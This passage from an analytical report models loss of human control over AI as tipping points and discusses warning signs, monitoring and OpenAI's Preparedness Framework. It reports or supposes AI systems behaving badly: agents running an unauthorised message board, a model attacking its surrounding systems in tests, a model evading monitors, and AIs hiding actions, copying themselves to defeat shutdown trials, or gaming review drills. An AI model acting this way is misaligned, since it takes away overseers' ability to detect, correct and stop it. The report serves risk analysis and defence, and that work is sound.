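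Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is an example of bifurcation tipping. On their account, even if AI stopped improving once it outperformed people at nearly everything, competition would keep removing people from decisions, so no equilibrium with real human influence would remain. They also mention that AI may develop faster than regulators can adapt, which suggests rate-induced tipping, but slower progress would only delay the result.

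The deciding assumption is that people keep influence only while institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and still is. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a condition under which weak ones would never have formed, as in a system with two stable states. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway does not show what would happen if nobody needed their labour.

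*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. The objection is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose account includes temporary recoveries and a declining capacity for self-correction.

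Resistance could change how the scenario should be sorted. Suppose that every unit of lost control provokes enough resistance to remove half a unit of pressure:

dx/dt = x − x³ − p + 0.5(1 − x)

The threshold rises from 0.385 to about 0.64. At p = 0.5, control now settles at 0.71 instead of collapsing. If resistance is twice as strong, there is no threshold, and control declines smoothly as pressure rises and recovers when pressure falls.

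In this equation, resistance is strongest when people have least control. Kulveit and colleagues expect the opposite, because a government with advanced AI could predict and stop protests before they had any effect. The historical evidence is inconclusive. *Why do we need social singularity?* concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct impact, but they faced employers who still needed workers.

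The scenario also has to explain why disempowerment would be global. *Why do we need social singularity?* predicts that Europe, China and the United States will follow different paths because their institutions differ. Chin and colleagues attribute humanity's past resilience to having many parts that did not all fail in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would override such differences, since countries that kept people in charge would fall behind. A country could still accept being poorer to keep more human control, if its rivals could not force it to change.

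### A rapid intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, so capability increases greatly in a short time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this with a nuclear chain reaction in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If each neutron releases 0.99 new ones on average, the reaction dies out after about 100 neutrons in total. If each releases 1.01, one neutron leads to about 21,000 in the thousandth generation.

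This threshold is in AI capability, so a scenario about loss of control must also describe what happens after it is crossed. We can classify such a scenario by asking whether people could have stayed in control if capability had stopped at the level the explosion reached and they had decades to prepare for that level. If so, the speed of the explosion caused the loss of control; otherwise, the level of capability did.

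| Scenario | Does the good equilibrium survive? | Route | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis | Not if every superintelligence would escape | Bifurcation, or noise-induced if misalignment is a rare mistake | How often developers would get a superintelligence's goals wrong |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis | Yes, until the trigger | Noise-induced after erosion, with some effect of speed | Society in 2040 would have lasted without the cyberattack |
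| Stix and colleagues' vulnerable society | Yes, while safeguards hold | Noise-induced after erosion | Vulnerability stops increasing before the threshold |
| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | No | Bifurcation | People keep influence only while institutions need them |
| Rapid intelligence explosion | Disputed | Rate-induced if it does, bifurcation if it does not | Whether people could control superintelligence given enough time |

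### When shocks and speed act together

An intelligence explosion might be slow enough for institutions to follow and still be fatal if a shock came at the wrong moment. Slyman and Jones (2022), in *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert*, study this combination in a version of the drifting landscape used earlier to explain rate-induced tipping:

dx = ((x + y)² − 1) dt + σ dW

The forcing y rises from 0 to 3 along an S-shaped curve, and r sets how steep the curve is. The stable equilibrium and the basin boundary stay 2 units apart. Without noise, the system tips only if r reaches 4/3.

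Slyman and Jones ran 3,000 simulations at r = 1, three-quarters of the critical rate, with σ = 0.15. The system tipped within 30 time units in 193 of them, about 6 per cent. At that rate it would not tip without noise, and by their approximate formula, noise of that strength alone would take more than 10⁵¹ time units on average to tip it.

Because the state lags behind, a much smaller push is enough to tip it. Slyman and Jones measure how strongly noise must push against the system's own motion. Their measure is 5.33 when the landscape is still and 0.054 at r = 1. Even at r = 0.5, well under half the critical rate, it is 0.68, about an eighth of the still value. A rate too slow to cause tipping by itself can therefore still make shocks much more dangerous.

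Freezing the forcing does not reveal this danger, because the frozen landscape has the same hill at every level of forcing. In *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping*, Ritchie and Sieber (2016) tried an approximation in which the spread of likely states moves with the landscape but keeps its shape. This gave a nearly constant escape rate, so it did not capture the effect of speed. They got a better estimate by tracking how the spread shifts and changes shape while the forcing is moving fast.

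The AI equivalent would be a regulator that lags behind the technology but would eventually catch up. A serious breach during the fastest years of deployment could end its authority, although it would have survived the same breach a decade earlier or later. Either avoiding the breach or slowing deployment would have preserved control, so the scenario is both noise-induced and rate-induced.

Sometimes the routes cannot be separated even in principle. Hastings and colleagues point out that there is no strict border between noise-induced and rate-induced tipping when random disturbances are strongly correlated over time. For example, a decade of hostility between two governments could count as either a shock or a change in forcing.

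### Does the speed of takeoff matter?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but say their argument does not depend on it. The argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. Speed matters to them because it affects how soon people must act. In this report's terms, they assume that no good equilibrium exists once AI is capable enough. If pressure in the basic cubic equation rises to 0.5 and stays there, control is lost whether the rise takes ten years or a thousand.

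People who want to slow AI down so that mistakes can be corrected assume that a good equilibrium exists, or that people could create one, and that people would move towards it given time. A commenter under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apparently the philosopher William MacAskill, denies wanting a race to superintelligence and mentions having written about the need to slow the intelligence explosion.

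The two positions are closer than they sound. The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* notes that the book often limits its claim to AI built "with techniques like those available today". Under that limit, the threshold depends on the state of research. Suppose the threshold in the cubic equation starts at 0.385 and better safety techniques raise it by 0.01 a year. If pressure starts at zero and rises by 0.02 a year, it overtakes the threshold after 38.5 years. If pressure rises by only 0.008 a year, it never does. The collapse in the first case would still be bifurcation tipping, but a slower rise in pressure could prevent it. The first sorting question therefore has to cover every level on the way, with the techniques available at the time.

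It is still disputed whether safety research would make good use of the delay. Researchers can learn from failures of weaker systems, but those lessons may not apply to a system capable enough to hide its failures. If they do not, the threshold stays where it is and the delay only postpones the loss of control.

Collier's *More Was Possible* is a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED). A comment defending the review, posted under the reply *Contra Collier on IABIED*, accepts that the chance of disaster may be unacceptably high and does not claim that gradual progress would make AI safe. It objects that the book is meant to show that no current plan can work at all, a much stronger claim that a single workable plan would refute. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a plan for superintelligence, so it is still uncertain whether the good equilibrium exists.

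Under that uncertainty, slowing down can be worthwhile even for someone who doubts it will be enough. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that no good equilibrium exists, in which case any speed of progress leads to loss of control. Suppose also that if one does exist, fast progress leads to loss of control 60 per cent of the time and slow progress 20 per cent. Slowing down then reduces the total risk from 80 to 60 per cent.

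But slower change can increase the risk if society has to pass through a period of high vulnerability, because a longer passage allows more shocks. At p = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, the chance of tipping is roughly 24 per cent over 10 years and 75 per cent over 50. A slowdown during such a period reduces the risk only if people use the extra time to lower the pressure or weaken the shocks, or if it prevents a later rise in pressure that would have been worse.

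Researchers could test part of the disagreement by keeping an AI model unchanged for several years and measuring whether people get better at detecting and stopping its misbehaviour. If people don't improve, giving institutions more time is unlikely to help with stronger systems. Improvement would support the case for slowing down, but only for AI of about that capability, so Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right about systems that surpass people.

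## Which warning signs work for which route

A reader can work out which route a finished scenario took by asking what would have happened under other conditions, but people living through the events have only the record so far. The warning sign researchers use most is *critical slowing down*, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a fold.

### Why recovery slows near a fold

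Close to a stable equilibrium, the pull back towards it is roughly proportional to the distance from it. If y is that distance, then

dy = −αy dt + σ dW

Here α is the recovery rate, and σ dW again stands for random pushes of strength σ. For the cubic equation used earlier, dx/dt = x − x³ − p, the recovery rate at the equilibrium is α = 3x² − 1. At the fold, x² is 1/3, so α is zero and the valley floor in the landscape picture is flat.

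An observer who cannot measure α directly can track the variance and autocorrelation of y instead. The variance settles at σ²/(2α), and the correlation between observations made a time Δ apart is e^(−αΔ). Both rise as α falls because each push takes longer to fade, so the pushes add up and successive observations become more alike.

The table shows what happens when pressure p rises until the recovery rate halves, with σ = 0.1 and time measured in years.

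| | No pressure | p = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of control x | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Recovery rate α | 2 | 1 |
| Time to close 63% of a gap | 6 months | 12 months |
| Variance | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| Correlation between quarterly observations | 0.61 | 0.78 |

At p = 0.27, the system is 71 per cent of the way to the threshold at 0.385. Control has fallen by less than a fifth, but recovery takes twice as long. The same slowing occurs near the fold in Jolakoski and colleagues' model of human thinking.

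A forecaster can try to extend the trend in α to zero. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) explain in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that near a fold, α² falls in a straight line if the forcing rises steadily. In the example, α² drops from 4 to 1, and a line through those values reaches zero at p = 0.36, slightly before the collapse. A line through α itself reaches zero at 0.54, long after the collapse. But near a Hopf bifurcation, where a steady state gives way to oscillations, α itself falls in a straight line, so the forecaster has to know which kind of bifurcation is coming.

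Short records are a more basic problem. An estimate of the recovery rate α from T years of continuous observation has a standard error of about √(2α/T). To detect a fall in α from 2 to 1 per year at two standard errors, an observer needs about 24 years of data before the change and 24 after it. That is 48 times the original recovery time of six months, so about a year of data on each side would be enough for a system that recovered in a week. Critical slowing down is therefore more useful for the daily work of a monitoring team than for a legislature.

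### Shocks and fast change leave recovery alone

Ashwin and colleagues point out that neither noise-induced nor rate-induced tipping requires a change in stability, so there is no reason to expect slower recovery beforehand. If pressure stays at zero and a large shock ends human control, the correlation between quarterly observations is 0.61 both just before the shock and a century earlier. To assess the risk of noise-induced tipping, an observer needs to know the size and frequency of shocks and the size of the margin. The observer can then estimate the probability of tipping within a given period, but not the date.

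Variance and correlation together can help separate the routes. If disturbances grow from σ = 0.25 to 0.4 while the landscape keeps its shape, the variance rises 2.6-fold and the correlation stays the same. Rising variance with steady correlation suggests stronger shocks, and a rise in both suggests weaker recovery. The second inference is less reliable. Hastings and colleagues note that both can rise in a purely linear system, which cannot tip, if the disturbances become more correlated over time.

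When stability erodes before a shock, slower recovery from small disturbances can reveal the erosion. As pressure rises from 0 to 0.2, the recovery rate falls by a third, from 2 to 1.32. At a noise level of σ = 0.3, the same rise in pressure cuts the mean time to tipping by a factor of about 30, so a modest slowdown can accompany a very large increase in the risk of tipping.

For rate-induced tipping, the lag is the quantity to watch. In the linear model of the software firm, a small disturbance fades at a rate of 2 a year whether the volume of code is constant or grows by 590 changes a week each year, just below the critical speed of 600. But the lag, which is the shortfall in review capacity, is 0 in the first case and 295 in the second, against a limit of 300.

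Ashwin and colleagues identify an exception in which methods based on slowing down may work. When the landscape drifts steadily, a change of coordinates can turn the critical rate into a fold. In their example with μ = 0.25, disturbances around the lagging path fade at a rate of 2√(0.25 − r), where r is the drift rate. The fading rate is 1 without drift, 0.5 at r = 0.1875 and zero at the critical rate of 0.25. An observer sees this decline only if the drift speeds up gradually. If r jumps from 0.1 to 0.3, the state starts to run away without any earlier slowing in recovery from disturbances.

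The lag is also hard to measure, since nobody can see the equilibrium the system is moving toward. For fast forcing, Du Plessis and colleagues suggest estimating the moving threshold that separates recovery from tipping and measuring the system's distance from it. This requires a reliable model of the system and a forecast of the forcing. For AI, the forecast would have to cover how fast capability and deployment will grow, and forecasters disagree about this.

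### Flickering between two states

Some systems switch back and forth between two states before settling in one, which researchers call *flickering*. *Deep Learning and Dynamical Systems Approaches to Critical Transitions* (Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, 2025) distinguishes flickering caused by slow changes in outside conditions from flickering caused by random disturbances alone. At the software firm, weeks of careful review might alternate with weeks in which reviewers approve everything. That would be evidence that a second state exists and that ordinary disturbances are strong enough to push the firm into it.

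Variance is a poor detector of flickering because a burst of stronger noise raises it too. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo compared flickering with such bursts in six simulated systems, with 300 simulations for each. Variance distinguished the two little better than chance, while a neural network trained on simulated examples did much better. On real data, the network detected flickering before an ancient drying of the climate in Ethiopia and in the body temperatures of two dormice about to hibernate, but it missed the flickering in two other dormouse records.

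Flickering also requires that the system can easily return from the second state. In the cubic equation with p = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, control lasts about 36 years on average, but returning from the uncontrolled state takes about 180,000 years on average, so the system would almost certainly stay there after the first switch. Flickering could therefore warn of a reversible loss of control, but its absence is only weak evidence against the danger of a permanent one.

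### Can machine learning find earlier signs?

In *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), Huang, Bathiany and colleagues looked for patterns that variance and correlation do not capture. One of their three systems is the drifting landscape in which Slyman and Jones combined noise with the speed of forcing. The forcing moved at a rate of 1.25, just below the critical rate of 4/3, so whether a run tipped depended on the noise. About 37 per cent of the 300,000 runs tipped.

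In a comparison of 60,000 runs that tipped with 60,000 that did not, correlation looked the same in both groups and variance rose in both, so neither measure distinguished the groups. Neural networks trained on the runs were right about 60 per cent of the time 100 time steps before tipping and 95 per cent of the time 10 steps before, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If an institution with the same dynamics closed 63 per cent of a gap in six months, 100 steps would be a year and 10 steps about five weeks. A company could stop a test run in five weeks, but passing a law would take far longer.

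Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each distance from the tipping time, but a real forecaster would not know that distance. The networks also learned from tens of thousands of runs with known outcomes, and no such collection exists for societies that developed AI.

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, tried to reduce the need for such data by training a model, TipPFN, on millions of simulated tasks involving bifurcations. It can assess a new system from a short record and up to three example runs of that system. The scores below are averages calculated from their results. A score is the chance that a method ranks a run that is about to tip as riskier than one that is not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

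| Test | Rising variance | Huang and colleagues' network | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard bifurcations | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Four rate-induced systems | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Recordings before epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

TipPFN had no skill on average at predicting rate-induced tipping until it had examples from the same system. A software company with many teams might supply such examples if some of its teams had already lost effective review. Society as a whole has none. On the seizure recordings, every method was close to chance even with examples, which is a reason not to rely on success in simulations.

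The comparison also favours TipPFN in some respects. The older networks need at least 500 time steps, but Sevinchan and colleagues gave them records of 128 steps or fewer that had been stretched or padded. In the synthetic tests, TipPFN had access to extra variables that responded to the forcing. Several of the researchers work for kausable, a company that develops such methods.

### An ocean current that can tip in all three ways

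Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic anticipation of AMOC transitions under critical forcing magnitudes and rates*, tested prediction where all three routes are possible, using a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation adjusted to match a detailed climate model. The forcing is fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic. Without noise, the circulation collapses if the inflow slowly passes 0.53 million cubic metres per second, or if it reaches only 0.41 million within 200 years. With noise, even a slow increase in inflow causes collapse at about 0.43 million on average.

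Zhang and colleagues ran 20,000 simulations for each combination of final inflow and speed. For many combinations, some runs collapsed and others survived under identical forcing. They conclude that the safe limit is a zone across which the probability of collapse changes, and that a limit based only on slow forcing without noise would badly understate the risk.

The main test raised the inflow to 0.42 over 800 years and used 50,000 runs that collapsed and 50,000 that survived. Variance and correlation had no predictive skill 200 or 150 years before collapse, but a neural network had some. About 100 years before collapse, the network's typical estimate for the runs that later collapsed rose above the range that contained 99 per cent of its estimates for the survivors. The network was less accurate under some fast forcing, perhaps because those runs left less data before the collapse. Training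 it on many combinations of inflow and speed helped.

Before training the network, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the average path of the surviving runs from every record. We could not do this for the real ocean, because we have only one record and do not know the average path of oceans that survive. The same would be true of human control over AI, so the network's skill in the simulations is an upper estimate of its skill in practice.

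### False alarms and missed events

When tipping is rare, most warnings from even a fairly good alarm are false. Suppose 5 of 100 institutions are approaching a threshold. An alarm that detects 80 per cent of them and wrongly sounds for 20 per cent of the others gives 4 correct warnings and 19 false ones, so only 17 per cent of its warnings are correct. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore insist on testing alarms on systems that did not tip as well as on those that did. A study of collapsed institutions alone could measure the 80 per cent detection rate but not the rate of false alarms.

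Changes in record-keeping can cause false alarms too. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that smoothing data, filling gaps and merging instruments alter variance and correlation. For example, if an institution with a recovery rate of 2 switched from quarterly to monthly reports, the correlation between successive reports would rise from 0.61 to 0.85. Halving the recovery rate would raise it less.

Observers can miss an approaching bifurcation if they watch the wrong variable. Hastings and colleagues describe pairs of systems in which one drives the other and only the driven system tips, so data from the driver contain no warning. If AI developers drive the change and hospitals lose the ability to oversee their systems, even perfect records from the developers would not show that the hospitals were recovering more slowly from disturbances.

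An alarm can also fail when the forcing suddenly speeds up or another part of the system becomes the weakest. The best setting for an alarm depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed warning would do. Du Plessis and colleagues observe that if a precaution has no downside, people should take it without waiting for a warning.

### What could people measure for AI?

There are no past cases of permanent loss of human control over AI, so researchers cannot check warning signs against them. They can still ask which quantities in the model have measurable counterparts. The table lists four candidates.

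| Indicator | Route it could reveal | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect and correct an incident | Bifurcation, if similar incidents take longer and longer to correct | Scattered disclosures of unlike incidents |
| Performance in drills without AI | Bifurcation, and the margin against a sudden loss of AI or staff | A few trials of skill, mostly in medicine and education |
| Backlog in human review | Rate-induced | Organisations can count it from their own logs |
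| Share of decisions that people can still reverse | Noise-induced, because it limits recovery from a shock | Organisations would first have to list and test such decisions |

**Time to detect and correct.** OpenAI took about ten weeks to notice its agents' unauthorised message board, and Australia's government learned of the breach of its health portal after about three months. These two incidents are too few and too different to show a trend. A longer list could make detection seem to be getting faster when it isn't, because an incident that began last month appears on the list only if someone found it within a month. Analysts can avoid this by leaving out the latest months and counting only incidents found within a fixed time of their start. An AI system that concealed its actions would bias the list further, because the actions it concealed most successfully would never appear.

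Staged incidents would give better evidence, since the organisers know when each one started and how large it was. Suppose each incident lowers x by 0.2 in the cubic model with σ = 0.1. After six months, 0.07 of the drop remains if the recovery rate is 2, and 0.12 if it is 1. About ten staged incidents in each period would be enough to distinguish the two rates by two standard errors. Ten similar teams could run them in parallel in six months, whereas passive observation would take 24 years. Each incident must be small compared with the margin, or the test could tip a team.

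Shorter correction times could also be misleading, because AI tools may be fixing small faults quickly while people lose the ability to handle large ones. Du Plessis and colleagues describe the general danger that a policy can make a system more stable by one measure while shrinking its basin of attraction. Staging incidents with and without AI tools would help reveal whether people are losing this ability.

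**Drills without AI.** The 2026 colonoscopy trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues in Norway, which retested doctors after they lost access to AI, comes close to a drill of this kind. A single drill measures only the current level of skill, which falls late in the cubic model, so a good result is weak evidence of safety. Organisers could learn about the margin by making the drill harder, for instance by removing a third of the staff as well as the AI, and finding when the remaining staff can no longer cope.

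Results from different years are comparable only if the tasks stay equally hard and the organisers choose participants in the same way. Staff who know the date of a drill will prepare for it. If the drill uses planted faults, as at the software firm, an AI that recognised them could point them out and stay silent about real ones. The share of faults caught would then overstate human control. To prevent this, people would have to plant the faults without the AI's knowledge and check the results without its help.

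In human review, the warning sign for rate-induced tipping is a backlog that grows faster each week, because this means the gap between incoming changes and review capacity is widening. The size of the backlog can mislead, because it grows even when that gap is constant. If 200 more changes arrive each week than reviewers can check, 2,000 are waiting after ten weeks, but the gap is still 200 a week. A few weeks of data can't distinguish a widening gap from a seasonal rush.

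The backlog may also shrink because review has become worse. Reviewers who spend ten minutes on each change instead of twenty can clear the backlog but miss more faults. Managers can clear it overnight by exempting low-risk changes from review, and an AI that decides which changes count as low-risk could exempt its own. The firm should track the backlog together with the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, and record every revision to the rules on what needs review.

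**Reversible decisions.** The percentage of decisions that can be reversed treats them all as equally important. If a company can reverse 990 of its last 1,000 decisions, the score is 99 per cent, even if one of the other ten gave an AI system sole control of the backups. Decisions can also become harder to reverse over time. A hospital may be able to return to its old procedures in January but not in December, after the staff who knew them have left. A label assigned when the decision was made would not reflect this, so organisations would have to regularly try to undo a sample of past decisions.

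These tests would measure how much an organisation could recover, but not how often it will need to. A few years without incidents would not be enough to estimate that either. Concealment could also make the results misleading. For example, if an AI system had secretly copied itself elsewhere, a trial shutdown would succeed, and the decision to deploy the system would wrongly count as reversible.

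## Choosing measures to fit the route

Most measures against loss of control act mainly on one route. Limiting AI capability keeps the forcing below a threshold, isolating AI systems from the internet makes shocks smaller, and releasing them more slowly gives people time to keep up.

| Measure | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on capability or delegation | The level of the forcing | A shock at a permitted level, or a rise to that level that is too fast to follow |
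| Isolation, backups and incident response | The size of shocks and the recovery from them | The good equilibrium disappears, or people fall too far behind |
| Staged release, slower scaling and faster institutions | The speed of change relative to adjustment | AI reaches a level at which no oversight can last, or a large shock arrives |

In the cubic equation dx/dt = x − x³ − p, a limit that holds pressure at 0.3 rules out bifurcation tipping because the threshold is 0.385. But the margin at that pressure is 0.45, so a single shock of 0.5 would end human control.

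Backups protect against shocks only if they fail independently. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions will together miss 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if they are copies of the same model.

Strengthening people's ability to correct faults helps on all three routes. If institutions pull control back twice as hard, the cubic equation becomes dx/dt = 2(x − x³) − p and the threshold pressure doubles to 0.77. At a pressure of 0.2 and a noise level of 0.3, the chance of tipping within ten years falls from roughly 24 per cent to 0.4 per cent. In the drifting landscape used earlier for rate-induced tipping, the same change doubles the critical rate from 0.25 to 0.5. It does much less against heavy-tailed shocks, cutting their ten-year risk at a pressure of 0.2 only from 20 to 13 per cent. Regular practice without AI also helps on more than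 one route, since it lowers the pressure to delegate and preserves the skills people need after a shock.

### When OpenAI could not rule out "Critical"

Several AI companies have rules that tie safeguards to what their models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

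On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, which it linked to both Astra and the Hugging Face breach. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

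The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model generally on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, but initially gave only a small group of testers the most advanced hacking functions.

The rule led OpenAI to act 25 days before it confirmed the rating, because the company treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. In November the company announced that it can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026)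 reports. In the Hugging Face case people took weeks to notice and understand what the agents were doing, so stopping the agents faster would have saved little time on its own.

Shocks may become rarer but harder to detect. In simulated tests based on the breach, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of cases when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

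The threshold allowed capability to keep rising once OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers and rated it Critical as well. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that this model turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for Sol. The framework has no level above Critical, so further progress in hacking will not cross a new threshold unless OpenAI adds one. The company has said it will revise the framework.

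A rule of this kind also depends on noticing in time that the threshold has been crossed. In July, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face attack appeared to show that OpenAI's models had already reached Critical, although OpenAI had rated Sol only High.

### Why a limit on level can miss danger from speed

The software firm from earlier sections can lose effective review while its volume of code changes is far below any sensible limit. Suppose it handles 1,000 changes a week and a rule caps the volume at 10,000. If weekly volume grows by 2,000 a year, the firm's shortfall in review capacity passes 300, the most it can tolerate, after about two months, when volume is 1,360. Volume would not reach the cap until more than four years later.

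OpenAI's decision to release Astra similarly depended on whether the company's own safeguards were adequate. That is a sensible test for shocks, but it does not establish whether software maintainers, hospitals and regulators can adapt as quickly as new models arrive, and few of them could change much in 27 days.

The framework's threshold for AI self-improvement does include speed. AI can reach Critical by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. But three months at that pace would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace, or about 3.5 doublings of METR's time horizon at one doubling every 4.3 months. The hypothetical institutions that could survive a gap of 1.5 doublings would have passed their limit after about six weeks.

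The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls this threshold too permissive, and impossible to measure because OpenAI has defined neither a generational improvement nor "several months". It proposes halting when an independent body judges that AI can complete, half the time, tasks that take a human expert two months. This would probably trigger earlier, but it again limits the level of capability. It also requires tests with tasks far longer than the 16 hours that METR could reliably measure in May.

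A rule could instead make each step depend on whether people have caught up with the last one. Suppose the software firm raises volume only when the resulting shortfall will not exceed 300. With steps of 250 changes a week, it can grow by 279 a year. With steps of 100 it can grow by 493 a year, and very small steps bring it close to the critical speed of 600. Staged release therefore slows progress less if the stages are small. The rule requires the firm to measure how far behind its reviewers are, for example by planting faults.

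### Proposals to slow down

Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. He also wants the companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. The stated reason is that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

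One objection is that rivals will not slow down. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and halves its speed while its closest rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after a year. From then on, the most advanced AI improves at the original speed, six months behind where it would otherwise have been. A slowdown by one company therefore gives institutions extra time but does not lower the long-run speed they have to keep up with.

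Competition also weakens the rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, after revising its framework, would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Money adds to the pressure, since OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

The objection applies less to measures against shocks. A company that isolates its agents makes an escape from its own systems less likely, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's two-week pause set capabilities back by at most about a tenth of a doubling, which is too little to matter for rate-induced tipping. The pause was useful because the company worked on isolation and monitoring in the meantime.

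Another objection is that delay postpones benefits, including some that make people safer. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that its maker, Mozilla, began fixing them soon afterwards. Had the model come a year later, attackers might have found some of these flaws first. Pachocki considers the need for such defences the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

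Kahn finds this argument circular, because it proposes more powerful AI as the remedy for the dangers of powerful AI. The argument can still be right if faster training improves defences more than it increases the danger. In the linear model, the shortfall settles at v/k, the speed of change divided by the recovery rate. Suppose faster training raises v by 50 per cent. The shortfall grows by about 15 per cent if the resulting tools raise k by 30 per cent, but shrinks by about 6 per cent if they raise k by 60 per cent. Anyone who defends fast training on these grounds should therefore estimate both effects.

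### Crossing a threshold and coming back in time

A slowdown or reversal can still work after the forcing has passed a threshold. As explained earlier, the state moves slowly just beyond a fold, so control can survive a short overshoot. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* gives the condition for avoiding tipping:

d · a · t² ≤ 16

Here a is the largest overshoot, t is the time the forcing spends above the threshold, and d is a property of the system, equal to the square of the recovery rate divided by the distance to the threshold, both measured just below the threshold. The formula assumes that the overshoot is small and that the forcing changes slowly and reverses smoothly.

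For the basic cubic equation, d is 4√3, or about 6.93. If pressure peaks 0.1 above the threshold, it must fall back below the threshold within √(16/0.693), or about 4.8, time units.

People could estimate d before reaching the threshold. At a pressure of 0.27, the recovery rate is about 1 and the threshold is 0.115 away, so they would estimate d at 8.9. They would conclude they had 4.2 years when they actually had 4.8, an error on the safe side. But the estimate requires knowing where the threshold is, and nobody knows that for human control over AI. Random disturbances also make the limit less sharp.

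An overshoot is safe only if someone can reverse it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights other people have downloaded. Staged release through the company's own service therefore keeps withdrawal possible, while publishing the weights does not.

The overshoot also affects the cost of prevention. Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk (2026), in *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations*, look for the least effort that prevents a fold from tipping a system:

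dx/dt = λ − α(t) + u(t) − x²

The constant λ keeps the system stable, α(t) is a temporary harmful forcing, and u(t) is the countermeasure. The control effort is the total of u² over time, so a countermeasure of strength 2 for one year takes 4 units of effort, while one of strength 1 for two years takes 2. The countermeasure can let the forcing cross the threshold, as long as it keeps the overshoot mild and short enough to avoid tipping.

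Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk prove that any given pattern of remaining forcing has exactly one critical speed in this model. The system tips if the pattern unfolds more slowly than this and survives if it unfolds faster. They can then find the cheapest countermeasure by comparing patterns, each at its critical speed. This optimum has a serious drawback for policy because at the critical speed the state ends up on the basin boundary, where the slightest extra disturbance could tip it. A government that used this method for AI would therefore have to spend more than the cheapest solution requires.

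### When reversing too fast causes the collapse

If a short overshoot is safer than a long one, the fastest possible reversal might seem best. Ritchie and colleagues describe an exception called *return tipping*, in which a system survives the approach to a threshold but collapses because the forcing retreats too quickly. With h for how far the forcing is below the threshold, their example is

dx/dt = x[h − (x − 1.5 − 4h)²]

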